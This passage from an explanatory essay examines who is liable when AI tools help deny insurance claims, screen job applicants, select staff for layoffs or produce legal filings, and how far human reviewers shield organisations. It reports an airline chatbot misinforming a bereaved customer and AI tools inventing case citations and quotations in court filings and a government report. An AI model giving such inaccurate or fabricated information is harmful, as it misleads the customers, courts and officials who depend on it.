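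Certifying the class will be hard. The proposed class consists of people who lost benefits because of nH Predict, and the court may have to study each patient's file to find out whether the tool caused the denial. Doing that thousands of times would defeat the purpose of a class action. If the plaintiffs claimed the value of the care each patient lost, they would also have to establish how much care each one needed.

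The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed on 17 August, avoids the second problem by describing a "price premium", the amount members overpaid for a plan that promised human review and allegedly didn't provide it. Hypothetically, if 100,000 members had each overpaid by $5 a month for two years, the damages would come to $12 million, a sum that could be calculated without opening anyone's medical file.

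UnitedHealth wants to defend itself with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing a price that a regulator has accepted. In their August filing, the plaintiffs try to keep that defence out of the case. They argue that UnitedHealth raised it more than a year after the deadline, and that they would have needed different evidence to rebut it, including what the company told regulators about its practices.

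### One denial a second

naviHealth also worked for Humana, another large insurer, which faces a similar class action over nH Predict. The lawsuit against a third insurer, Cigna, raises a different problem. Potter writes that the plaintiffs there accuse Cigna of using a system called PxDx, with which its doctors could deny claims in batches at about one a second. Cigna is fighting the case.

At that speed, a doctor would deny 3,600 claims in an hour. The plaintiffs in *Lokken* say that software took the doctor's place, whereas Cigna's doctors allegedly did sign the denials. If the allegation is true, their oversight was purely nominal. That should be easier to prove than the claims against UnitedHealth, because a computer log of thousands of sign-offs an hour needs much less interpretation. The *Lokken* plaintiffs have to reconstruct how much a forecast influenced people who deny having relied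 on it.

An insurer accused of letting AI refuse claims without a doctor's review could argue that some claims need no medical judgement. If a plan never covers a certain test, a doctor would have to refuse the claim whatever the patient's history, so reading that history wastes time. This is a fair defence of the refusal itself, but a poor one if the insurer told its members that a doctor would consider each claim, or if the law required a doctor to do so.

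### How a supplier can be liable for its customers' hiring

Unlike a patient with an insurance policy, a job applicant has no contract to enforce against the employer or the company that made its software. Applicants have instead turned to discrimination law, which doesn't always require proof of intent. Under the "disparate impact" rule, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it rejects far more people from a protected group and the employer can't justify it by the needs of the job.

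Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening software and got none of them. He alleges that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers that had turned him down.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let *Mobley v. Workday* go ahead on the theory that Workday might be the employers' agent. Workday had argued that its customers do the hiring. But federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents, so if a company pays an outside recruiter to reject applicants, the recruiter can be liable for discriminating against them. Lin saw no reason to treat software differently if it does the same job. A company doesn't become an agent by selling a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants, but Mobley alleged that Workday's tools themselves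 recommended some applicants and rejected others.

Lin ruled mostly for the applicants again on 22 June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Over Workday's objection, she held that California's law could protect people elsewhere who applied for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its Californian headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't followed the right procedure to add it.

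Workday denies the claims. It says its tools look only at qualifications and don't make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". Lin has not decided whether any of that is true.

Even if recruiters make every final choice, that may not help Workday much. Suppose 100 applicants have a gap in their employment because of illness and 100 equally good ones have none. The software shows a recruiter 20 of the first group and 50 of the second, and she interviews half of those she sees from each. She has treated them alike, but 10 people from the first group get interviews, compared with 25 from the second, and she can't correct the difference because she never sees the other applicants.

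The agency theory also allows claims against the supplier, which has the evidence. An employer that rejects 40 people may have too few cases to reveal a pattern, while its supplier screens applicants for thousands of employers. Suing the supplier doesn't remove the employer's liability, and an employer that buys screening software may be liable for a model it has never tested.

The disparate-impact rule is contested. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the US Justice Department argued in June 2026 that federal guidelines on enforcing the rule conflict with the main employment discrimination statute. In September, the attorneys general of 14 states issued joint guidance to the contrary. If the federal rule weakens, Lin's holding that Californian law can apply to applicants in other states will matter more.

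### Twenty-six people at Meta

Mobley could tell from the timing of his rejection that software had probably played a part, but employees who lose their jobs in a mass layoff often have no such clue. Twenty-six people whom Meta had selected for layoff sued the company in July 2026. Carrier Management (2026) describes the case as apparently the first against a major US company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs. Meta was cutting about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce.

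The plaintiffs allege that Meta used internal AI systems to score and rank its staff. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that these systems allegedly drew on keystrokes, screen content, messages and how much each person used AI tools. The plaintiffs say the systems kept measuring staff while they were on medical or parental leave, so their scores fell. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes their claim that the layoff list did not come from "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work".

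Meta says people made its layoff decisions. Linh Doan, a human resources director, told the court that business leaders based their choices on job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, function, skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. She said they couldn't see who had taken leave, as CXM's *Meta Says Humans, Not AI, Made Its Layoff Decisions* reports.

Both sides could be partly right. Suppose two engineers work equally well, but one is on leave for three of the six months that a performance rating covers. If the rating depends on total output and nobody adjusts it, her score is half her colleague's. A manager who then picks the employees with the lowest ratings chooses her himself, without knowing about her leave. Hiding the leave stops him from deliberately punishing her for it, but also from noticing why her rating is low. Meta hasn't accepted that its ratings worked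 this way, but the plaintiffs claim that its performance reviews depended partly on how far employees had adopted AI, which would be difficult to do while on leave.

On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to halt Meta's layoffs. He found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions" but hadn't shown they were likely to win. He wrote that they couldn't establish how Meta had chosen them because "they were not in the rooms where it happened" (Reuters' *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* (2026)). He also held that money could later make up for most of what they stood to lose, such as pay, health insurance and shares.

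Four of them, however, held work visas that Meta sponsored and might have to leave the country within 60 days. Orrick ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected those four, according to the law firm Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. Meta supplied an individual reason for each. It said that one, a scientist, had performed worse than the colleagues it kept and that his leave had "played no role". Most laid-off workers never learn that much, but the explanation leaves open how Meta arrived at his rating.

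Explanations for four people, or even 26, can't reveal a pattern among 8,000, but the full list might. If, to use invented figures, 6% of Meta's staff had taken leave in the past year but 15% of those laid off had, the gap would need explaining whether software or managers had produced it. A worker with those figures would have strong evidence of a problem before she knew its cause.

The figures are hard to get because the plaintiffs, like most American workers, have agreed to settle disputes with their employer in private arbitration. Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers, told Reuters that even someone who proved in arbitration that a system discriminates "left and right" couldn't share the evidence with colleagues. On 24 August, Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get a longer order protecting their jobs, because the record hadn't persuaded him that they would probably win. He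 thought arbitration was likely to suit their claims better and noted that they could ask there for an independent audit of the layoffs (Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). An audit of the whole list would be better evidence than another declaration from either side.

### A score that applicants never see

Job applicants filed *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* in a Californian court in January 2026, and their case does not require them to prove that software discriminated or made a mistake. Eightfold sells hiring software that allegedly gathers data about applicants from sources including social media, and scores how likely they are to succeed. According to Mills, the plaintiffs argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, like the firms that sell credit reports and background checks, and that it never told them it was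 compiling a profile.

Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, an employer that wants such a report must tell the applicant and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy, and if she disputes an entry, the agency that compiled the report must investigate. If the Act covers Eightfold's scores, an applicant whose profile included another person's dismissal could find the mistake and have it corrected, whereas at present she would only get a rejection email.

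Having a human reviewer is almost no defence against this claim. The Act assumes that a person will read the report and make the decision, because that was how employers used background checks in 1970. Even if a recruiter weighs the score carefully, the applicant still has a right to know about it. In the SCHUFA case, the European court gave people a similar right by treating the credit score itself as a decision.

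The theory could fail, depending on what Eightfold does. A company that only processes applicants' CVs on behalf of the employer they applied to can argue that it is the employer's tool and does not report on anyone. That argument is weaker if the company adds data from elsewhere. The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, without proof of loss, so damages for a million applicants could be between $100 million and $1 billion.

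### Air Canada's chatbot

After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's real policy, which didn't allow claims after the trip. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused the claim.

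In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, to Jake Moffatt, a passenger its chatbot had misinformed. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal member said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. She found that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. She also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

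*Moffatt v. Air Canada* was a small case whose reasoning doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information, not a decision about someone's rights. But the stakes could easily be higher. If an insurer's chatbot told the woman with the broken hip that she had a month to appeal when she had only days, she could lose her care because she believed it, and the insurer would have trouble arguing that she should have read the small print.

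### What the reviewer did for the defence

| Case | Human role | Effect on the defence so far |
|---|---|---|
| *Lokken* | UnitedHealth says only doctors deny care | Hasn't ended the case, because whether doctors decided is the main question |
| Cigna | Doctors allegedly signed denials in batches | Could hurt Cigna if the alleged speed is right |
| *Mobley* | Workday says its customers do the hiring | Didn't get the case dismissed |
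| Meta | Meta says business leaders chose | Helped defeat the request to halt the layoffs |
| *Kistler* | Employers use the scores to choose | Doesn't answer the claim that applicants should have been told |
| *Moffatt* | Nobody checked the chatbot's answer | Air Canada lost |

Having a human decision-maker has helped most in the lawsuit against Meta, where the people suing could not see what the managers did. It has helped UnitedHealth less, because the company had promised its members that clinicians would decide. An organisation that makes such a promise must be able to show that its reviewers made the decisions.

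In these American cases the burden of proof is on the plaintiffs, who have to rely mostly on records that the other side holds, whereas Uber lost in Amsterdam because it couldn't show what its reviewers had done. Keeping few records might help an organisation defend itself against 26 people who need an emergency order within days, but it is much riskier in a case that lasts four years. A company with no files has only its employees' memories to answer the plaintiffs' statistics, and destroying records once a lawsuit is likely can bring separate penalties.

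The most useful records for a defendant are ones that reviewers made at the time for their own work. An assessment that a doctor recorded before she saw the software's forecast is better evidence of independence than a declaration that her employer's lawyers drafted three years later. Notes that mention facts the software didn't have are also useful, as are overrides that her managers let stand.

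The most damaging records are likely to be targets for agreeing with the software, savings forecasts that assume shorter care, and minutes showing that a review board discussed a high reversal rate without acting on it. Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce the kinds of files that would contain such records, if they exist.

The same note can help either side in a lawsuit. Suppose the insurer's doctor had written in the file of the woman with the broken hip, "Can't stand unaided, so I'm not following the forecast." The insurer could use the note as excellent evidence that he made up his own mind. But if the insurer marked him down for long stays at his next evaluation, the note would also strongly support the patients whose care he ended afterwards.

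## Who answers when a person misses an AI's mistake?

Patients and job applicants mostly sue the organisation that used the AI or the company that sold it. But only the insurer's doctor signed the letter that ended care for the woman with the broken hip. If the decision was wrong, people may well blame him first. Whether he deserves the blame depends on what he could have done with the time and information he had.

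### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system can play a similar role. When the system fails, that person takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot needs those readings, so it disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled. As the angle became more extreme, the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the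 warning sounded again. The plane hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators gave several causes, including the crew's responses, their training and how the aircraft gave them information. According to Elish, American news outlets focused on the pilots. A typical story didn't mention until its second half that Airbus had already begun replacing this kind of sensor because of icing. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. Yet US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, no matter how much of the flight the software controls.

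The pilots made a mistake, and Elish accepts that they should have had the knowledge and time to correct it. But she objects that people who accept "human error" as the explanation usually mean the operator's error, and don't go on to consider the role of designers and managers.

The pattern isn't universal. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation machine, to give patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it hadn't delivered the dose. The operator couldn't have known, and the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish also writes about how the press and the public see accidents rather than about legal liability, and a few well-chosen accidents can't show how often the pattern occurs. Since 2019, courts, juries and a government department have assigned blame for missed machine errors in several lines of work, and the results only partly fit her idea.

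### Lawyers who file invented cases

A chatbot asked for legal precedents may give convincing citations to cases that don't exist. If a lawyer files them, courts treat the filing as a breach of the lawyer's own duty, wherever the citations came from.

The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A trainee barrister representing a man seeking temporary housing cited five cases that didn't exist in her written argument. The reference number she gave for one belonged to a real case about a charity's business rates. She denied using AI tools for her research, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were.

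The court thought the barrister had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would be contempt of court. The judges decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior, and referred her to her regulator. An earlier judge had ordered payments of £2,000 each from her and the law centre that instructed her.

The court reasoned that lawyers must check research before they use it, whether it came from AI, a trainee or an internet search. Judges have to be able to rely on what lawyers put before them, and the lawyer who files a document vouches for it. In this case, the barrister could easily have looked up the cases on the National Archives' website or in a law library.

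The judges ruled on a second case at the same time, a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank. The client had done the legal research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that didn't exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. The client accepted responsibility and tried to absolve his solicitor, but the court refused because checking the law was the solicitor's job.

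Blame does not always fall on the person closest to the mistake. In the housing case, that person was a paralegal, who had sent the other side an email brushing off the fake citations. Internal records showed that the barrister had drafted the email and a supervising solicitor had approved it, and the court found the paralegal "not at fault in any way". It referred the solicitor to his regulator and asked the barrister's regulator to consider whether her chambers had supervised her properly. The judges also warned the heads of chambers and law firms that courts would ask in future what they had done to prevent such mistakes.

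American judges reason similarly. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false brief, not by using AI to draft it. The court fined two immigration lawyers and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Their firm had unlicensed law graduates write the legal arguments, and neither lawyer normally checked the citations. The government's lawyers didn't point out the invented cases in their reply either.

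Much of the penalty was for how the two lawyers explained the errors. They blamed typing or copying, and one repeatedly told the judges that nobody had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. The court wrote that a prompt and honest explanation might have earned them a lighter penalty. In October, the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026) confirmed that one of them was also suspended from the immigration courts, where immigration lawyers do much of their work.

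Ohio's supreme court went further on 24 November 2026 and suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). She had been dishonest about four invented cases, but she had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, so her suspension doesn't show how the court would punish a single unchecked citation.

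Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such decisions called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers those in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The total was 690 in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States (Vaquill AI, 2026). The count includes decisions involving people who represented themselves and omits invented cases that nobody noticed.

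### Deloitte's refund

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to review the department's system for penalising job seekers who don't meet their obligations. The final report, dated July 2025, credited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford with two works she never wrote. Its summary of a case about Robodebt, the scheme that had wrongly claimed back welfare payments, included an invented quotation from a judge. A welfare academic, Christopher Rudge, spotted the errors, and the department learned of them from a journalist.

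Letters in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* explain how this happened. The department had agreed to let Deloitte use certain AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte's staff had also used AI to complete and format citations and to summarise the court case, and the firm accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department complained that Deloitte had first apologised for poorly transcribed references without mentioning AI. It asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the contract. Paoli (2025) reported in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that the firm would pay a partial refund.

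Deloitte didn't publicly blame a junior employee, although one might have expected it to on Elish's account. In Deloitte's (2025) apology to the department, the firm's Australian chief executive took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". She also mentioned "appropriate actions" under internal policies, so some employees may have faced undisclosed consequences.

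There is good reason to hold the firm responsible, because the department's contract was with Deloitte, not with individual staff, and Deloitte decides how much time its staff get to check a report. But if the refund was only the final instalment, the firm kept nearly four-fifths of its fee. Australian senator Barbara Pocock wanted it to repay the full amount, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*.

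Deloitte maintains that the corrections didn't affect its findings. That is possible, since the team had also examined the system's code, but it would mean that the nonexistent sources never supported those findings. Rudge said the consultants had used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy", citing it without reading it.

### The radiologist's double bind

A lawyer can look up whether a case an AI cited exists, but a radiologist who disagrees with an AI about a scan has nowhere to look up the answer and may learn it only when the patient gets worse.

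A randomised experiment led by researchers at Brown University and published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 tested how jurors might judge a radiologist who missed something on a scan. The 1,334 participants, all US adults, read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In each case, the mistake stayed the same and only the details about AI changed. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for reading scans, 72.9% of participants found against the radiologist when the AI had flagged the brain bleed, compared with about 56% when the radiologist had worked without AI and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed.

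The difference between 50% and 56% could be due to chance, so agreeing with an AI that misses something gives a radiologist little reliable protection. Overruling an AI that turns out to be right makes her legal position much worse. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing what the AI found could be worse for her than missing it without AI. She might also be sued for following a false alarm and sending a healthy patient for a risky procedure, but the experiment didn't test that.

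This gives her a reason to over-rely on the AI. Suppose it flags 100 scans, and only five show a real bleed. A careful radiologist dismisses 94 of the flags and is wrong about one. She has spared 93 people needless tests, but they won't testify for her if the patient with the missed bleed sues, and the AI's flag will be in the file. If she confirms all 100 flags instead, nobody can accuse her of ignoring the AI, but her review is no longer useful.

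The jurors had some reason to react this way, because a correct flag is some evidence that a competent radiologist could have seen the bleed. It is weaker evidence if the AI also flags many healthy scans. When participants learned how often the system's flags were false, the share who found against the radiologist in the brain-bleed case fell to about 49%. The effect was smaller in the cancer case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports that participants judged the radiologist less harshly when given the AI's error rates. A hospital that has measured its system's false alarms can therefore help its doctors defend themselves in court as well as read scans.

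How the radiologist worked also matters. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a missed brain bleed. Almost 75% found against a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once, and 53% against one who had reviewed it twice. Both made the same mistake, so the jurors were presumably rewarding visible effort. But a second look takes time, and a hospital could require one mainly because it looks good in court.

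The participants judged short written accounts, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so these percentages don't measure a radiologist's chance of losing a real case.

### Drivers and Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

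In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver, McGee, 67% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million. At the same rate, McGee's would be about $86 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which made its total far larger than McGee's share even though the jury found him twice as much at fault.

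The verdict fits what McGee and Tesla could each control. McGee's job was to watch the road, and he could have left the phone on the floor. But Tesla decided how the system dealt with a driver who looked away, and how to describe the system to buyers. Drivers who believe they can almost let go of the wheel will be bad at following an instruction to hold it. Elish quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, saying in 2015 that a related feature was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", and then that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel.

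Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)), and Tesla's appeal is pending. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argue that the verdict would in effect require carmakers to add features that aren't standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the appeals court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million.

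An earlier crash fits Elish's idea much better. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona while a paid safety driver sat at the wheel. Uber's software did not recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

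She may well have been looking at a screen, much as McGee was looking for his phone. The results differed partly because a civil jury can divide responsibility by percentages, while a prosecutor has to decide whether to charge each party with a crime. People harmed by an AI's mistake will usually get a fuller account of who caused it from a process that can blame several parties at once.

### When is it fair to blame the reviewer?

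It is fair to blame a reviewer for missing a mistake if checking for it was her job and she could realistically have done it. The barrister in *Ayinde* meets both conditions. Looking up five cases at two minutes each would have taken her ten minutes. The paralegal doesn't meet the first condition, because verifying a barrister's citations wasn't part of her work.

Some errors are easier to check for than others. The Ninth Circuit points out that AI also misdescribes real cases, and that a lawyer may notice this only by reading the ruling closely. Suppose a law partner gives a junior lawyer one hour to check 40 citations. With 90 seconds for each, she can confirm that every case exists but can't read the rulings. She is at fault if an invented case gets through, but the partner deserves more of the blame if a misdescribed one does.

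The insurer's doctor is in a similar position if his employer gives him 72 seconds to review a file in which the crucial note is on page 40. Most of the blame then belongs to whoever set the pace. *The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026) argues that this will become normal because the law leaves liability with people, who can read only so much, while companies have an incentive to produce ever more AI output. Reviewers therefore become moral crumple zones. The paper proposes that companies limit AI output to what people can check, for instance with hard caps on daily caseloads. The argument is theoretical, but the remedy puts the duty on the employer, who sets the pace.

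A rushed doctor isn't always blameless. By signing, he tells the patient that he has reviewed her case. If he has known for a year that he can't review cases properly and has never objected, he shares some responsibility, even though he might have lost his job for objecting. If he did object and his managers ignored him, his share is much smaller.

One way to judge a particular mistake is to give several competent colleagues the same file, mixed in with others, and the same 72 seconds to review it. They must not be told about the mistake, because an error looks obvious to anyone who knows where it is. If most of them find the nurse's note, the doctor was probably careless, but if nearly all of them miss it, replacing him won't help.

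### Does the threat of blame keep people careful?

The best argument for holding reviewers personally responsible is that they would otherwise have little reason to do tedious work well. A doctor who knows his employer will answer for every mistake might sign without reading. Elish herself accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since a machine can't be held accountable to society in the same way.

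Some evidence supports this view. The research on accountability and automation bias suggests that people defer to a machine less when they have to justify themselves to others. Sanctions have also changed how some lawyers work. The immigration firm in the Ninth Circuit case hired a licensed lawyer to read every brief its graduates write, and the head of the law centre in *Ayinde* told his colleagues to check every citation a barrister gives them. Both were facing punishment at the time, so they had a motive to look reformed, but the changes are specific and sensible.

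Overall, though, recorded cases are rising. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in Charlotin's database for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 10 October. By June 2026, American courts had been punishing lawyers for filing invented citations for three years. That month, a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from one case because both sides had filed them (Steptoe).

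Sanctions may be having an effect even though the count of filings that cite fake cases has risen. Far more lawyers now use AI, and judges and opponents have learned to look for fake cases. If ten times as many filings relied on AI but only five times as many cited fake cases, lawyers would have become more careful. Nobody knows how many filings rely on AI, so nobody can calculate what share of them cite fake cases.

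Fear of punishment can also lead people to hide mistakes. The two immigration lawyers blamed typing errors. When a court asked the Ohio lawyer for copies of the four invented cases she had cited, she sent 1,395 pages of other rulings. Courts try to counter this by punishing dishonesty more harshly than the original error, but that helps only if lawyers know it before they panic.

Personal liability works best when being careful is also the safest choice for the reviewer, as it is for a lawyer checking whether a case exists. It works less well for the radiologist, who may best protect herself by agreeing with every alarm. The threat of losing his licence can't help the insurer's doctor do a six-minute review in 72 seconds, though it might give him a reason to refuse the workload.

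## When does the public see reliance on AI as irresponsible?

Suppose the woman with the broken hip falls at home, and her daughter tells a newspaper that an AI ended her mother's care. Some readers will be angry because the predicted date was wrong, others because the doctor signed the letter without reading the nurse's note, and others because they think a machine should have no part in such a decision. Evidence that addresses one complaint may not address the others. An insurer could prove its forecasts are usually right and still not satisfy a reader who thinks only a person should decide when care ends.

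Public anger usually mixes the complaints together, as it did over Robodebt, the Australian scheme that claimed back supposed welfare overpayments.

### A false debt from correct arithmetic

Robodebt used a simple automated rule, not machine learning. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, says it "was not technically an AI system". It still matters to the debate about AI because a government let software make high-stakes decisions and removed most of the people who used to check them.

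Australian law bases welfare benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. The Department of Human Services divided each total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer reported, and compared the average with what the person had declared at the time. If the average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the department claimed some of the benefit back.

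Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and draws benefits for the other half. Her A$26,000 of earnings averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
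| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not relevant, as she claimed nothing | A$200 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

She declared her income correctly and owes nothing, but the department would demand 13 × A$400, or A$5,200, and could add a 10% penalty. If her employer had reported the exact dates of the job, the same rule would have put all her earnings in the right half of the year and produced no debt.

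Robodebt's arithmetic was correct, but the scheme wrongly treated an average as evidence of what a person earned in a particular fortnight. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that few people without standard full-time hours earn the same amount all year. Students fare especially badly under averaging because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

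### How the department removed the checks

For years, the department had compared its records with the tax office's and treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give more precise pay details.

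Under Robodebt, the mismatch became enough to create a debt unless the person could disprove it. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department went from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week after the online system fully launched in September 2016. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The letters asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

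In 2015 trials, only about 40% of people got in touch with the department. Many of the others had moved or didn't understand what the department wanted. The department averaged their income anyway. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who went through the online system.

Sun's summary of the Royal Commission's message, "There should have been a human in the loop", is only partly right. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff did the work but still relied on the tax data if someone didn't reply. An employee following that rule would have approved the false A$5,200 debt. Previously, people were protected because an officer had the time and the legal power to ask an employer for the missing facts.

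### Warnings, refunds and two settlements

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging, and falsely said that the way income was assessed would not change.

By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts and the despair they caused, including a young man's suicide. Ministers defended the scheme. Some people appealed to a tribunal and won because an average couldn't prove a debt, but the department corrected only their cases and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, which made this easier. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that averages couldn't establish a debt without further evidence.

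The Royal Commission, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". By then the government had agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel A$1.751 billion in debts.

The first robodebt class action ended in a settlement that paid out about A$112 million in 2022. It covered only interest on the money the government had wrongly taken, and would have given about half of the victims less than A$100, according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). After the Royal Commission, lawyers for the victims appealed. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) explains that they thought evidence that had emerged since the first settlement showed it was unfair. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to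 A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. Fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

Most of the official findings on Robodebt are about people, although the nickname suggests that a machine went wrong. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It called both cases serious corrupt conduct, but didn't refer either for prosecution because there wasn't enough admissible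 evidence. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised work on the proposal and later became prime minister.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that where the government automates decisions, people should have a clear way to seek review and a plain explanation of how the process works. It also recommended that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms, and that a public body have the power to audit them. Holmes agreed with the people who said the debts were wrong and that nobody had checked them, but not that software should never calculate what someone owes.

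### Biased software and biased managers

Experiments on blame help explain which failures make people angry. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues asked people to read about a fictional technology company that hired almost no women. Either an algorithm or a human resources specialist had rated women lower than men at the first stage, and a committee then chose from the remaining candidates.

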